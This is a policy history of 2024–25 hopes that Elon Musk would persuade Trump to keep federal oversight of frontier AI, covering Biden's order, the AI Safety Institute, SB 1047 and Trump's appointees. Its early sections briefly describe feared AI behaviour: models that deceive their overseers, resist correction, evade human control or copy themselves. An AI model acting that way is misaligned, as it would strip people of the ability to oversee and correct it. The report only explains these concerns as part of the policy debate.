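# AI safety advocates' hopes for Elon Musk in the second Trump administration

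## Musk, Trump and federal AI oversight before the 2024 election

Donald Trump won a second term as US president on November 5, 2024, with the help of Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Trump had promised to repeal the main federal policy on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Musk had warned for ten years that AI might destroy humanity, and he had asked governments more than once to supervise the companies building it. Some AI safety advocates, people and groups who campaign for measures to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, therefore hoped he would persuade Trump to keep or even strengthen federal oversight of the most capable systems. They needed an ally because that oversight rested on one executive order and one small office, which a new president could end without asking Congress.

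### Frontier models and existential risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2024 the best known were large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Training one takes a vast number of calculations over text and other data, and the largest training runs needed so many specialized chips that only a handful of companies could afford them. A government that wants to monitor frontier AI development therefore has to monitor only a few companies, which it can identify by the amount of computing they use.

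Existential risk from AI is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who worry about this risk argue that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most tasks, without a dependable way to make those systems pursue the aims their developers intend. A capable enough system with the wrong aims, they argue, might deceive the people in charge of it or resist correction. Not everyone in the field accepts this argument. *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’* (Seal, 2023) described tension at a British government summit between people who focused on existential risk and people who worried more about discrimination and misinformation.

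The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technology, published the best-known list of what AI safety advocates wanted from government in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. It also called for new AI regulators, official tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, outside audits, and legal liability for harm.

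No government imposed a moratorium. By 2024 much of the practical effort in the United States had gone into a more modest goal, which this report calls frontier oversight: government or independent testing, reporting or approval requirements for frontier models. The federal government already had some testing and reporting, but no approval requirement.

### The Biden order

The reporting requirements came from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order fills 36 pages in the Federal Register (*Executive Order 14110*, 2023) and covers safety, privacy, civil rights, jobs and the government's own use of AI. A small part of it deals with frontier models.

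Biden ordered the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The definition covered models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were models that could make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The last example is close to what people who worry about existential risk have in mind.

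Companies had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected that training from attack
- who owned and held the model weights (the file of trained parameters, which anyone who steals it can run), and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done about any problems.

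Until the government wrote its own guidance on red-teaming, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run for specific dangers, including whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software flaws, or copy and spread itself.

Because nobody can know in advance exactly what a model will be able to do, the order also set a provisional threshold based on computing. The duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps), or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) put the cost of training with 10²⁶ operations at more than $100 million. Anyone with a computing cluster that had a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report its existence, location and total computing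 power. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days, so the government would know of the machines that could produce a reportable model as well as the model itself.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over private industry for national defense, to make the reports compulsory without a new statute. The reporting provisions did not allow officials to stop a training run or hold back a release. A company that found an alarming result in its own tests had only to disclose it and describe its response. Any president can cancel a predecessor's executive order, as Hetzner pointed out in August 2024, and Trump canceled this one on January 20, 2025, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* page.

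### The AI Safety Institute

The week Biden signed the order, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would create a separate body, the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), to evaluate the most advanced models and support the department's work under the order. AISI would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) described NIST as a nonregulatory agency, best known for more than a century for its work in the physical sciences. AISI could write standards and run tests, but it could not compel companies to act.

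The Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading American AI companies in July 2023 and needed a body to check models against them. According to *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, an insider's account of the early US AI Safety Institute (AISI), the main aspiration was for AISI to design and run those tests. Elizabeth Kelly moved from the White House to become its first director in early 2024. That May, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo published a strategy for the institute and announced plans for an international network of similar institutes, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*.

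On August 29, 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that AISI had signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after public release. Government researchers would study the models' capabilities and risks with the companies, and planned to suggest safety improvements together with the UK's AI Safety Institute. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the memoranda were not legally binding. Either company could have withdrawn, and no developer had to sign one.

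In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum on AI that made AISI the main government contact for companies that wanted their models tested. The institute had 180 days to test at least two frontier models. It also had to issue guidance on testing and report its findings to the president's national security adviser. Its funding was too small for this work. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, put the institute's authorized funding for fiscal year 2024 at $10 million, the least that any of the comparable bodies in the UK, the EU, Canada and Singapore had announced.

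The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024), written two days after the election, pointed out that an administrative decision had created AISI and that Congress had never authorized it. The Commerce Department could therefore change the institute's purpose or close it without Congress, a weakness that mattered more once Trump had won. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. If a statute had established AISI, abolishing it would have required a vote in Congress, though Congress could still have underfunded it and an administration could still have neglected it.

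A law on the AI Safety Institute seemed possible. The Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee had each advanced a bill with bipartisan support, S. 4178 and H.R. 9497. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute* announced a letter in favor from more than 60 companies, nonprofits and universities. The group organized the letter with a technology trade association. Companies that disliked most proposals for AI rules could accept an institute whose standards were voluntary. But Congress had passed neither bill by the election.

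### Why Musk looked like an ally

Musk's public warnings about AI go back at least to October 24, 2014, when he spoke at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Live Science, *Elon Musk*, 2014). When an audience member asked about AI, he said it was probably the biggest existential threat to humanity, compared building it to "summoning the demon", and said he was increasingly inclined to favor some national and perhaps international regulation. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University published the remarks and mentioned that Musk had joined its advisory board some months before. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial, which the institute announced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015). Later that year he co-founded OpenAI, then a nonprofit, with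 the stated aim of protecting the world from runaway superintelligence. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and urged them to intervene (Morris, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, 2017).

He returned to the subject in 2023, after ChatGPT had brought it to general attention. Fortune (2023) listed him among the first 1,100 or so people to sign the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. That November he attended the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where he told reporters that the aim was an independent "third-party referee" that could observe the leading companies and "at least sound the alarm". William James's Reuters report also quoted him as saying that insight had to come before oversight. The next day Musk told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that regulation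 would be annoying but that a referee was a good thing. AISI became something close to this referee, an outside body that sees the models and can raise concerns but cannot forbid anything. An advocate could reasonably have concluded that Musk would want to keep the institute. His remarks contained little if any support for approval requirements or a halt to training, even though he had signed the pause letter.

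The most specific evidence came on August 26, 2024, when Musk endorsed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on frontier AI developers. He said it was a tough call that would upset some people, but that California should probably pass the bill. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill*, it applied to developers who spent more than $100 million building a model. They would have had to test the model, put safeguards in place, and be able to shut it down. The bill also protected whistleblowers and would have let the state attorney general sue developers over "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, supported the bill, while Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen opposed it. The legislature passed it, but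 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

This endorsement carried more weight than the earlier speeches because Musk now had something to lose. In 2023, the year of the pause letter, he had founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. By August 2024 it had opened a large computing cluster in Memphis, and Hetzner expected SB 1047 to affect it. The company gave Musk a commercial interest in later arguments about AI rules, but that interest could lead him to support or oppose a rule, since one that slowed xAI would also slow its larger rivals. One of those rivals was OpenAI. Musk had fallen out with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and sued the company. He also had a political grievance. Axios' *Musk is AI policy's giant question mark* (2024) set his decade of warnings beside his campaign against what he called "woke" AI, in which he treated many of the limits that companies place on their models' answers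 as censorship.

### The repeal pledge and Musk's place in the campaign

Trump shared that second complaint, and he had promised to cancel the Biden order long before Musk supported him. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023 he said he would do so on his first day in office, according to The Washington Times (2024). In its July 2024 platform, quoted by Fortune (2024), the Republican Party also promised to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and accused Biden of using it to impose left-wing ideas on the technology. In its place Republicans promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing", without saying what that would involve. The pledge did not settle what would happen to AISI, which the Commerce Department could keep running even if the order was repealed.

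Musk said in March 2024 that he would not give money to either presidential campaign. He changed his mind after a gunman tried to kill Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, that July. About six weeks later, while backing a candidate who had promised to remove the federal reporting duties, he endorsed SB 1047, a state bill with heavier ones.

Few donors have matched the scale of Musk's support for Trump. His political donations had been modest before that election cycle. In late October, Fortune (2024) reported from federal filings that he had given at least $132 million to help Trump and other Republicans, including $118.6 million through America PAC, a political group he had founded. The full amount came out only after the vote. Wright and Leeds-Matthews, in *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*, counted his spending through the end of December, including a payment of about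 $11 million on December 31.

Besides giving money, Musk organized much of the campaign's effort to get voters to the polls and used X, the social network he owns, to spread Trump's message and attack his opponent. Hetzner (2024), in *Trump’s victory speech hails ‘new star’ Elon Musk*, described supporters chanting Musk's name as Trump claimed victory in the early hours of November 6. Trump broke off to call him a "super genius" and told the crowd, "We have to protect our geniuses."

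## The case for hope and the doubts, November and December 2024

In the weeks after the election, it was unclear who would shape Trump's AI policy. He had said little about AI beyond promising to repeal the Biden order and keep the United States ahead of China. Musk, who spent much of November with Trump, was the adviser best known for fearing the technology. Advocates thought they had little time. TIME reported that Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both believed AI might become smarter than humans by 2026, the second year of Trump's term.

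### Max Tegmark's interviews in Lisbon

Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, was the most prominent advocate to state his hopes publicly. Musk had been a major donor to the institute, so Tegmark knew his views well but was not impartial about them. Tegmark gave several interviews at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, in the week after the election.

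Davies reported in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, for Euronews, that Tegmark thought Musk's influence could lead to more AI safety standards. Tegmark said that Republicans instinctively opposed all regulation, but that Musk had "put his money where his mouth was" by supporting California's SB 1047 when Sam Altman and Google would not. He did not predict that Musk would prevail, but said it would make a big difference whether Trump listened more to Musk or to the people around him who opposed regulation. He also told the Guardian that safety standards would be more likely if Trump listened to Musk.

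Tegmark wanted more than the survival of the Biden order. He called it "quite weak regulation" and thought its repeal would matter little. He was worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that can do all human jobs, including building more AI. Companies and countries were racing to build it first, and he called this a "suicide race" because he expected the winner to lose control of the result. He thought only binding national safety standards could stop the race among American companies. He expected China to adopt its own standards to protect itself from its own companies, which would give both governments reason to press their allies to follow. The Biden order was weak by this measure, but it contained the only compulsory federal reporting on frontier models, so its repeal would be a small loss only if something stronger replaced it.

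Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg, asked Tegmark on stage whether Musk's fears might lead Trump to adopt stricter AI policies instead of loosening rules to compete with China. "I hope so," he answered, according to Nextgov's *What Trump 2.0 means for tech and AI regulation*. He said political leaders already opposed being dominated by a new machine species and only needed to learn that it could happen. Musk, he said, could help Trump understand that it was not in the national interest for American companies to build something they might lose control of within two years, and that controllable "tool AI" was a better route to prosperity and strength.

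On November 18, Axios wrote that Tegmark and others were "counting on Musk to champion a tight leash on AI". Tegmark's own statements in Lisbon were more guarded.

Olson made a bolder forecast in *Musk's AI nightmares could blunt Trump's tech ambitions*, a column carried by the Anchorage Daily News. If Trump rescinded the Biden order, she wrote, readers should expect a replacement that did not look too different and still required companies to run safety checks. She assumed that Musk would be in a position to shape national rules, but otherwise hedged very little. Her forecast also went further than she seems to have realized, because the Biden order required companies to report the results of safety tests but not to run any. A rule that required testing would have been stricter than the order Trump had promised to repeal.

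Others were just as confident of the opposite. The day after the election, Axios (2024) judged that the Republican victory made AI much more likely to "run wild." Richard Schiff, an actor who spoke at another Web Summit session, called Musk the "shadow vice president" and expected the technology industry to get whatever it wanted. Asked in effect whether the new administration would regulate, he answered, "Probably not."

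### The petition to make Musk an adviser

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had organized the October letter supporting the AI Safety Institute, launched a petition on November 11 asking Trump to make Musk Special Advisor to the President on AI. The post would be new and would let Musk shape federal strategy. Firstpost's *Appoint Musk as special adviser on AI for White House* reported on the petition the next day, and MacKenzie's *New Campaign Calls for Musk's Appointment as Advisor on AI* gave its goal as 10,000 signatures within a month. David Robusto wrote an accompanying blog post for ARI about Musk's thinking on AI policy and the role he could play in the administration.

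ARI had to persuade Trump as well as people who worried about AI, so it appealed to both safety and national success. Satya Thallam, who ran its government affairs, said that Musk had "both pioneered AI advancement and consistently sounded the alarm" about the risks, and knew how to "make America lead on safe AI". In the petition, quoted in Fox Business' *Petition calls for Trump admin to appoint Musk as AI adviser*, ARI praised him for calling attention to "existential and catastrophic risks". It also mentioned his recent call for regulators to have insight into what large technology companies were doing with AI, the only specific policy it credited him with.

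Trump did not create the post. On November 26, Axios' *Trump eyes AI czar* (2024) reported, citing unnamed transition sources, that he was considering a White House "AI czar" to coordinate federal policy and the government's use of AI. The sources said Musk would not get the job but would have significant input into who did, and would be "intimately involved" in the debate. They said the czar would encourage investment in energy supply, work with agencies' AI officers and use AI to find waste and fraud. Axios did not list testing frontier models among the czar's duties.

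On December 5, less than four weeks after the petition began, Trump gave the job to David Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcast host. Trump wrote in *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump* (2024) that Sacks would guide the administration's policy on AI and cryptocurrency. ARI welcomed the choice. Thallam said in MacKenzie's *Trump Announces AI and Crypto Czar David Sacks* that the group was hopeful Sacks would be "a champion for responsible innovation". The statement did not mention Musk or the petition.

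### Other plans for a Republican administration

Some people working on AI safety made plans that would be useful whether or not Musk helped. They expected national security and economic interests to dominate any AI regulation in the next four years, and advised colleagues to choose projects that served those interests as well as safety. For example, closer monitoring of the supply chain for AI chips would make smuggling to China harder and give the government practice in tracking the hardware needed for dangerous systems. Better security at AI companies would protect American intellectual property and make dangerous models harder to steal. They thought that proposals that plainly slowed American companies had poor prospects, as did international treaties concerned only with safety.

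In this view, Musk's new influence was a bonus, and the most concrete of several signs that the administration might be open to safety measures. Ramaswamy, a businessman close to Trump, had called for companies to be legally liable for harm from AI, and Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's choice for director of national intelligence, had spoken about the danger of an AI arms race. GZERO Media cautioned that Gabbard had not explained her position on AI in detail. The same strategists thought an adviser like Musk might change Trump's mind about AI safety, but also expected leading companies, xAI in particular, to gain too much influence over the rules that applied to them.

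Otto Barten, director of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, had a more ambitious plan. In *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, which TIME published on November 15, he proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Countries that signed it, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. The idea built on "if-then commitments", which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers had recommended earlier that year and which take effect only if a model shows a specified dangerous ability. Barten proposed that the AI safety institutes of several countries, including the US one, decide when AI had come too close. Even after that point, a company could train a more general system if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below about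 0.002 percent a year, or one in 50,000, which he gave as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors.

Barten thought this might be politically possible because many people close to Trump recognized the danger. He named Musk, citing his years of warnings and his support for SB 1047. He also named Trump's daughter Ivanka and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, and noted that Trump himself had expressed concern. He wrote that a Trump government was perhaps "exactly what is needed" to get China to agree. The plan required much more influence from Musk than the petition did, because the president would have to accept a possible halt to American training and the plan gave a central task to an institute that Trump might soon close.

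### Four premises

Tegmark, ARI and Barten wanted different things from Musk, and none of them set out a formal argument. But the hope that he would secure federal oversight depended on four premises:

1. Musk's concern about existential risk was sincere.
2. He would spend his influence with Trump on it, even when he wanted other things from the president.
3. Trump would listen to him over advisers who wanted fewer rules.
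4. The result would be frontier oversight, rather than some other kind of AI policy.

Someone could find each of these likely and still doubt the conclusion, because all four had to hold. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 24 percent. If the alternative was a serious risk of extinction, those odds were good enough to justify a petition, which took little effort, but too poor for a movement to depend on. Oversight could also survive without Musk, since companies and members of both parties in Congress supported the AI Safety Institute for their own reasons.

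### Musk's sincerity and his stake in xAI

There was good evidence that Musk meant what he said. He had been giving the same warning for ten years, and for most of that time he had no AI company of his own to promote. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, reported that in the last days of the campaign he called AI a "significant existential threat" and put the chance that it "goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent. Olson wrote that Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, partly to help humans keep up with superintelligent machines. His fears had ended his friendship with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "species-ist" for favoring human consciousness over machine consciousness. The Hill's *Petition urges Trump to make Musk special adviser on AI* reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that he had tried to buy the AI company DeepMind to keep Google from acquiring it.

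Much of this evidence shows that Musk distrusted other people with AI. He bid for DeepMind, co-founded OpenAI and started xAI so that the technology would be built under his own influence. Someone can sincerely fear AI and conclude that he should build it himself, without wanting the government to inspect his work. Musk's support for SB 1047 is better evidence that he would accept government oversight, because the bill would have applied to xAI too.

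Axios suggested that since Musk was now racing to build bigger models, his position on regulation might become "less a matter of philosophy than of self-interest". Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and critic of Trump, wrote in the Financial Times that Musk's ownership in xAI gave him a serious conflict of interest in setting AI policy for all American companies (quoted in Goldman, 2024, *Elon Musk’s budget-cutter-in-chief role for Trump is a ‘dangerous combination’*). Richard Schoenstein, a litigation lawyer, told Goldman that Musk could steer government contracts to xAI or press for a crackdown on OpenAI and Anthropic. Hamid Ekbia, who directs an institute on autonomous systems at Syracuse University, said there was "no way for Elon Musk to be unbiased" (Maxwell School, *Ekbia Weighs In on Trump’s Plan to Name an ‘AI Czar’*).

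Olson did not think self-interest would make Musk a deregulator. She argued that looser rules would help his competitors as much as xAI and Tesla, and that his purchase of Twitter had shown he would put ideology and ego before money. This is a fair reply to the suspicion that he would abandon safety rules for profit, but a weaker one to Schoenstein's fear that he would use the rules against his rivals. A crackdown on OpenAI could satisfy Musk's ideology, ego and business interests at once, and other companies could then dismiss a sound safety proposal as an attack on them.

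ARI had anticipated this objection. It wrote in the petition that Musk would be an invaluable asset with "proper mechanisms in place to handle conflicts of interest". One precedent was Eric Schmidt, who advised the Pentagon while still a technical adviser to Google's parent company. He said in 2018 that people screened his communications so that he would not see any business between the two. But screening works best for particular contracts. Almost any rule on frontier models would affect xAI, so an adviser who stepped aside from everything that affected the company would have had very little left to advise on.

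The post Musk did get avoided the problem in a different way. Within days of the petition's launch, Trump had chosen him and Ramaswamy to lead the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new group for cutting federal spending. Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told Goldman that Trump had probably made DOGE an advisory body on purpose. Federal employees may not take part in regulation or contracting that could affect their own finances, but as an outside adviser Musk could keep his companies. Painter added that advisory committees still had to hold public meetings and publish their records. This would let people see a conflict of interest but would not remove it.

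### Whether he would spend his influence on AI

The best evidence that Musk would take up the issue was an October interview with Carlson. Transformer reported that Musk said he "would certainly push for having some kind of regulatory body" that could see what AI companies were doing and "ring the alarm bell". This was close to a promise to lobby Trump, for whom he was already campaigning. Musk could also get advice on the details from Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser at xAI who had been closely involved in SB 1047.

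Axios wrote that Musk had "two very different personas" on AI regulation and that nobody knew which would be advising Trump. He feared runaway superintelligence, but he had also built xAI around a commitment to drop guardrails against hate speech and misinformation. The clip he reposted from the Carlson interview in mid-November showed him calling Sam Altman untrustworthy. GZERO Media found a similar split in California, where he had backed the AI safety bill but gone to court to block a law on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings made with AI).

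DOGE gave advocates another reason to worry. On November 14, O'Brien and Krisher (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's own businesses sit front and center* Musk's claim that he and Trump had a "mandate to delete" regulations. Someone could want to abolish most regulations and still support the few that guard against extinction, but Musk would be asking Trump for a new regulator while telling the rest of the government to do with less. The AI Safety Institute was also easy to cut because it was small, new and not established by statute. Kate Conger, a reporter at The New York Times, told the Lisbon conference that the way Musk downsized Twitter was a model for what he wanted to do to the federal government. He had cut about three quarters of Twitter's staff and the service kept running, which she thought had encouraged him.

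He was also short of time. Fox Business noted that some Tesla investors already thought his other ventures distracted him too much, and DOGE added to them. AI policy seems to have lost his attention almost immediately. When Trump took office in January, Transformer could find no post by Musk about AI policy since the election.

### Whether Trump would listen

In November 2024, few people outside Trump's family seemed to have more access to him than Musk, who had paid for much of the campaign and stayed close to him afterward. Olson thought Trump's silence on AI also helped, because if it meant he did not care much about the subject, others could steer policy on it.

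Voters also seemed to agree with Musk. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Should Keep His New AI and Crypto Czar, David Sacks, Accountable* (2024) cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 76 percent of Republicans preferred mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models, with government oversight of their release. Transformer reported in January that the same share of Republicans in another of the institute's polls preferred Musk's views on AI to those of the investor Marc Andreessen. But the institute favors regulation, and people can support a policy in a poll without caring much whether it is enacted. Casey Mock of the Center for Humane Technology, another group critical of the industry, told Bloomberg that Republican lawmakers would probably concentrate on "kitchen table" problems, such as fake nude images of schoolchildren and cheating on homework.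 He thought they had a mandate to address those problems rather than AGI going rogue.

Musk also had competition for influence over Trump's AI policy. Goldman (2024), in *Think Donald Trump's AI policy plans are predictable?*, named Andreessen, Sacks and the investor Shaun Maguire among the possible advisers. Andreessen had opposed SB 1047. Chloe Autio, a policy consultant, asked Goldman how things would turn out with so many advisers competing and "so many powerful men with egos".

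JD Vance, the vice president-elect, had warned in July that rules written too soon would entrench the big technology companies and make it harder for new ones to compete, as Cooban recalled in *With Musk in tow, Trump eyes changes to government policies on AI*, an analysis for CNN. This was awkward for advocates of frontier oversight because it made their proposals look like a favor to big business, which many Republicans distrusted. They could answer that thresholds like those in the Biden order and SB 1047 spared small developers. But Vance would be in the White House for four years even if he fell out with Trump, while Musk's position depended on Trump's favor.

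Several commentators predicted that Musk's access would not last. GZERO Media called him the real influence on Trump's AI decisions "at least while the two are still cozy". Axios warned on November 18, less than two weeks after the victory speech, that Trump was fickle with his favors and that Musk might already be overplaying his hand. If they were right, Musk had to use his influence early, while Trump was choosing his staff. According to Axios's transition sources, he had a say in at least one of those choices, the AI czar.

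### Whether frontier oversight would follow

Even if Musk was sincere and persuasive, he might have won something other than what the advocates wanted. There were a few signs in their favor. The body Musk had described to Carlson resembled the AI Safety Institute, so Trump could have satisfied him by keeping an existing office. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank, told Goldman that many people inside and outside government wanted the AI Safety Institute to survive. He imagined Trump asking Musk whom he wanted to bring in to run it. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research group, told CNN it was possible that Trump would issue an executive order on catastrophic risk. But Adam Aft, a lawyer who specializes in AI, told Goldman that the AI Safety Institute was among the parts of Biden's policy most likely to go.

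The campaign against "woke" AI made the outcome harder to predict. Axios cited tests that the Department of Energy was running with Anthropic to make sure its Claude models would not help anyone build a nuclear weapon, the kind of danger Musk had warned about for years. But the measures companies were most likely to take in response looked a lot like what he and others on the right called censorship. Companies stop a model from explaining bomb designs or producing racist abuse in much the same way, by training it to refuse or by blocking its answers. A government could still test models for weapons knowledge and leave their politics alone, and Musk could have argued for that. Thierer expected pressure in another direction, possibly an executive order pushing companies to disclose or revise algorithms that the administration considered politically biased. That would be AI regulation, and Musk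 might have counted it as a success, but it would not reduce existential risk.

Competition with China was a deeper problem, because it undercut Tegmark's belief that leaders only needed to understand the danger. Matrice Jacobine, commenting on November 15 on *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (Otto, 2024), found it strange that Barten had counted Donald and Ivanka Trump as allies. Jacobine argued that their views came largely from people who took AGI seriously and concluded that the United States had to build it before China did. Tegmark considered that race suicidal, but a president could accept everything Musk told him about the power of AI and still decide to speed up. One commenter agreed with Jacobine's point but replied that knowing how powerful AGI could be is often the first step toward worrying about it, and that a treaty was more likely if leading politicians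 were thinking about AGI. The commenter acknowledged that their attention might also increase the risk.

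## Appointments and the end of the Biden order, December 2024 to February 2025

Trump had filled the main White House jobs in AI policy by Christmas 2024. In January he canceled the Biden order, then signed a short new one that set a different goal and left the details to those appointees. David Sacks, Sriram Krishnan and Michael Kratsios would therefore decide much of what happened to frontier oversight, which none of them had a record of supporting.

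### Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios

Sacks had the most prominent title, AI and crypto czar, but a limited legal position. According to Axios' *Trump picks David Sacks as his AI guy* (2024), he would be a special government employee, limited to 130 days of government work a year. He could keep running his venture capital firm and would not need Senate confirmation, but he would lack the direct powers of a more formal office. Axios wondered how much authority he could build "with only one foot in government". He lasted longer than many people expected and was still in the job in September 2025. According to Semafor's *David Sacks’ rules for success in Trump’s Washington*, he still had days left because he did not work in Washington continuously.

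Sacks's comments on AI rules were mostly hostile. When Biden issued his order in 2023, Sacks posted that America's one unparalleled asset was AI innovation "driven by a completely free and unregulated market for software development", and that this had just ended. *OpenAI’s nightmare* (Goldman, 2024) compared that post with others he had reportedly deleted, in which he favored faster technological progress but found "something unsettling" about OpenAI's declared mission to create AGI, and wrote that if the company might actually succeed, it was "a reason for concern". An advocate could have taken the deleted posts as a sign that Sacks was open to persuasion, although they concerned only one company, which he and Musk both disliked, while his attack on the Biden order applied to federal rules in general.

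Trump announced the appointments of Krishnan and Kratsios on December 22. Krishnan became senior policy advisor for AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he would work with Sacks, support American leadership in AI and coordinate policy within the government, according to Nextgov's *Trump announces more tech policy team members* (2024). He started his career at Microsoft and later held senior product jobs at Facebook, Twitter and other companies. From late 2020 he was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm of Marc Andreessen, who had opposed SB 1047.

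Kratsios would direct the same office and serve as Assistant to the President for Science and Technology. Axios (2024) reported that he had been chief technology officer in Trump's first term and, before that, chief of staff to the investor Peter Thiel. His earlier service is some evidence of the policy he would pursue. In 2019 Trump signed an executive order aimed at reducing legal and regulatory barriers to AI, according to CJR's *From ‘Mitigating Risks’ to Ensuring ‘Industry Leadership’* (2024). In January 2020 the administration issued guidance that federal agencies should avoid rules that hampered innovation. Adam Thierer told Goldman just after the election that Trump would probably pick up from there.

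People who worried about catastrophic risk reacted very differently to the December appointments, at least in public. In *CAIP Statement on Michael Kratsios and Sriram Krishnan* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group that had asked Congress to protect the AI Safety Institute, praised both men's experience and called their selection a sign of "an even-handed approach to AI policy". A month later Transformer called the new team "close to a worst-case scenario for AI safety". Its evidence was partly guilt by association, since Krishnan's old firm had campaigned against AI regulation and Kratsios was close to Thiel, who dismissed safety concerns. But the center's praise is even weaker evidence, because a Washington advocacy group has a strong incentive to congratulate officials it is about to lobby. The first Trump administration's record also supports Transformer's view of Kratsios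 better than the center's.

### Musk's part in the appointments

Musk had known Sacks for more than two decades. They had worked together at PayPal, and Sacks later invested in SpaceX. Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, also had a stake of undisclosed size in xAI, so the official in charge of federal AI policy stood to gain if Musk's AI company did well. In *Trump names Musk ally David Sacks "AI & crypto czar"* (2024), Axios said the appointment further cemented the influence of Musk and Thiel in the most important parts of government.

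It is less clear that Musk got Sacks the job. Transition sources told Axios in November that Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy would have a say in the choice, but this was a prediction made more than a week before Trump's announcement. When Axios and Goldman covered the appointment, they described Sacks as Musk's ally but did not credit Musk with the choice. In his best-known public response, Musk mocked his rival Sam Altman, replying with a laughing emoji when Altman congratulated Sacks on X.

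There is better evidence for Krishnan, whom Musk defended in public. Krishnan had interviewed Musk on an audio show that Krishnan hosted with his wife. Andreessen Horowitz helped finance Musk's purchase of Twitter, and Krishnan then represented the firm there and spent time in the "war room" with Sacks and other friends of Musk. Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage* (2024) recounted this history because the appointment had infuriated some of Trump's supporters. Krishnan, who was born in India, had argued for raising the per-country caps on green cards, and Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, attacked him for it. AP (2024) described the quarrel that followed as a rift between the technology executives around Trump and the supporters who had backed him for his hard line on immigration.

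Musk took Krishnan's side over Christmas. In a post quoted by New India Abroad, he argued that the United States would lose if it forced the world's best talent to "play for the other side". He was willing to fight Trump's own supporters over an AI adviser, but the dispute was about who could come to America to build AI and did not involve government testing of what they built.

Kratsios's known connection is to Thiel. Whatever Musk's part in the staffing was, it doesn't help the case that Tegmark and others had made in November. If he had a real say, he supported or at least accepted a czar who had attacked the Biden order. If he had little say, he had less influence over AI policy than they had hoped, despite the time he spent with the president-elect.

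### The revocation of January 20

Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day back in office through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), where it is the fifty-ninth of 78 Biden orders and memoranda listed for revocation. In the opening section, Trump complained about diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism", but he did not mention AI or say why he was ending the reporting duties.

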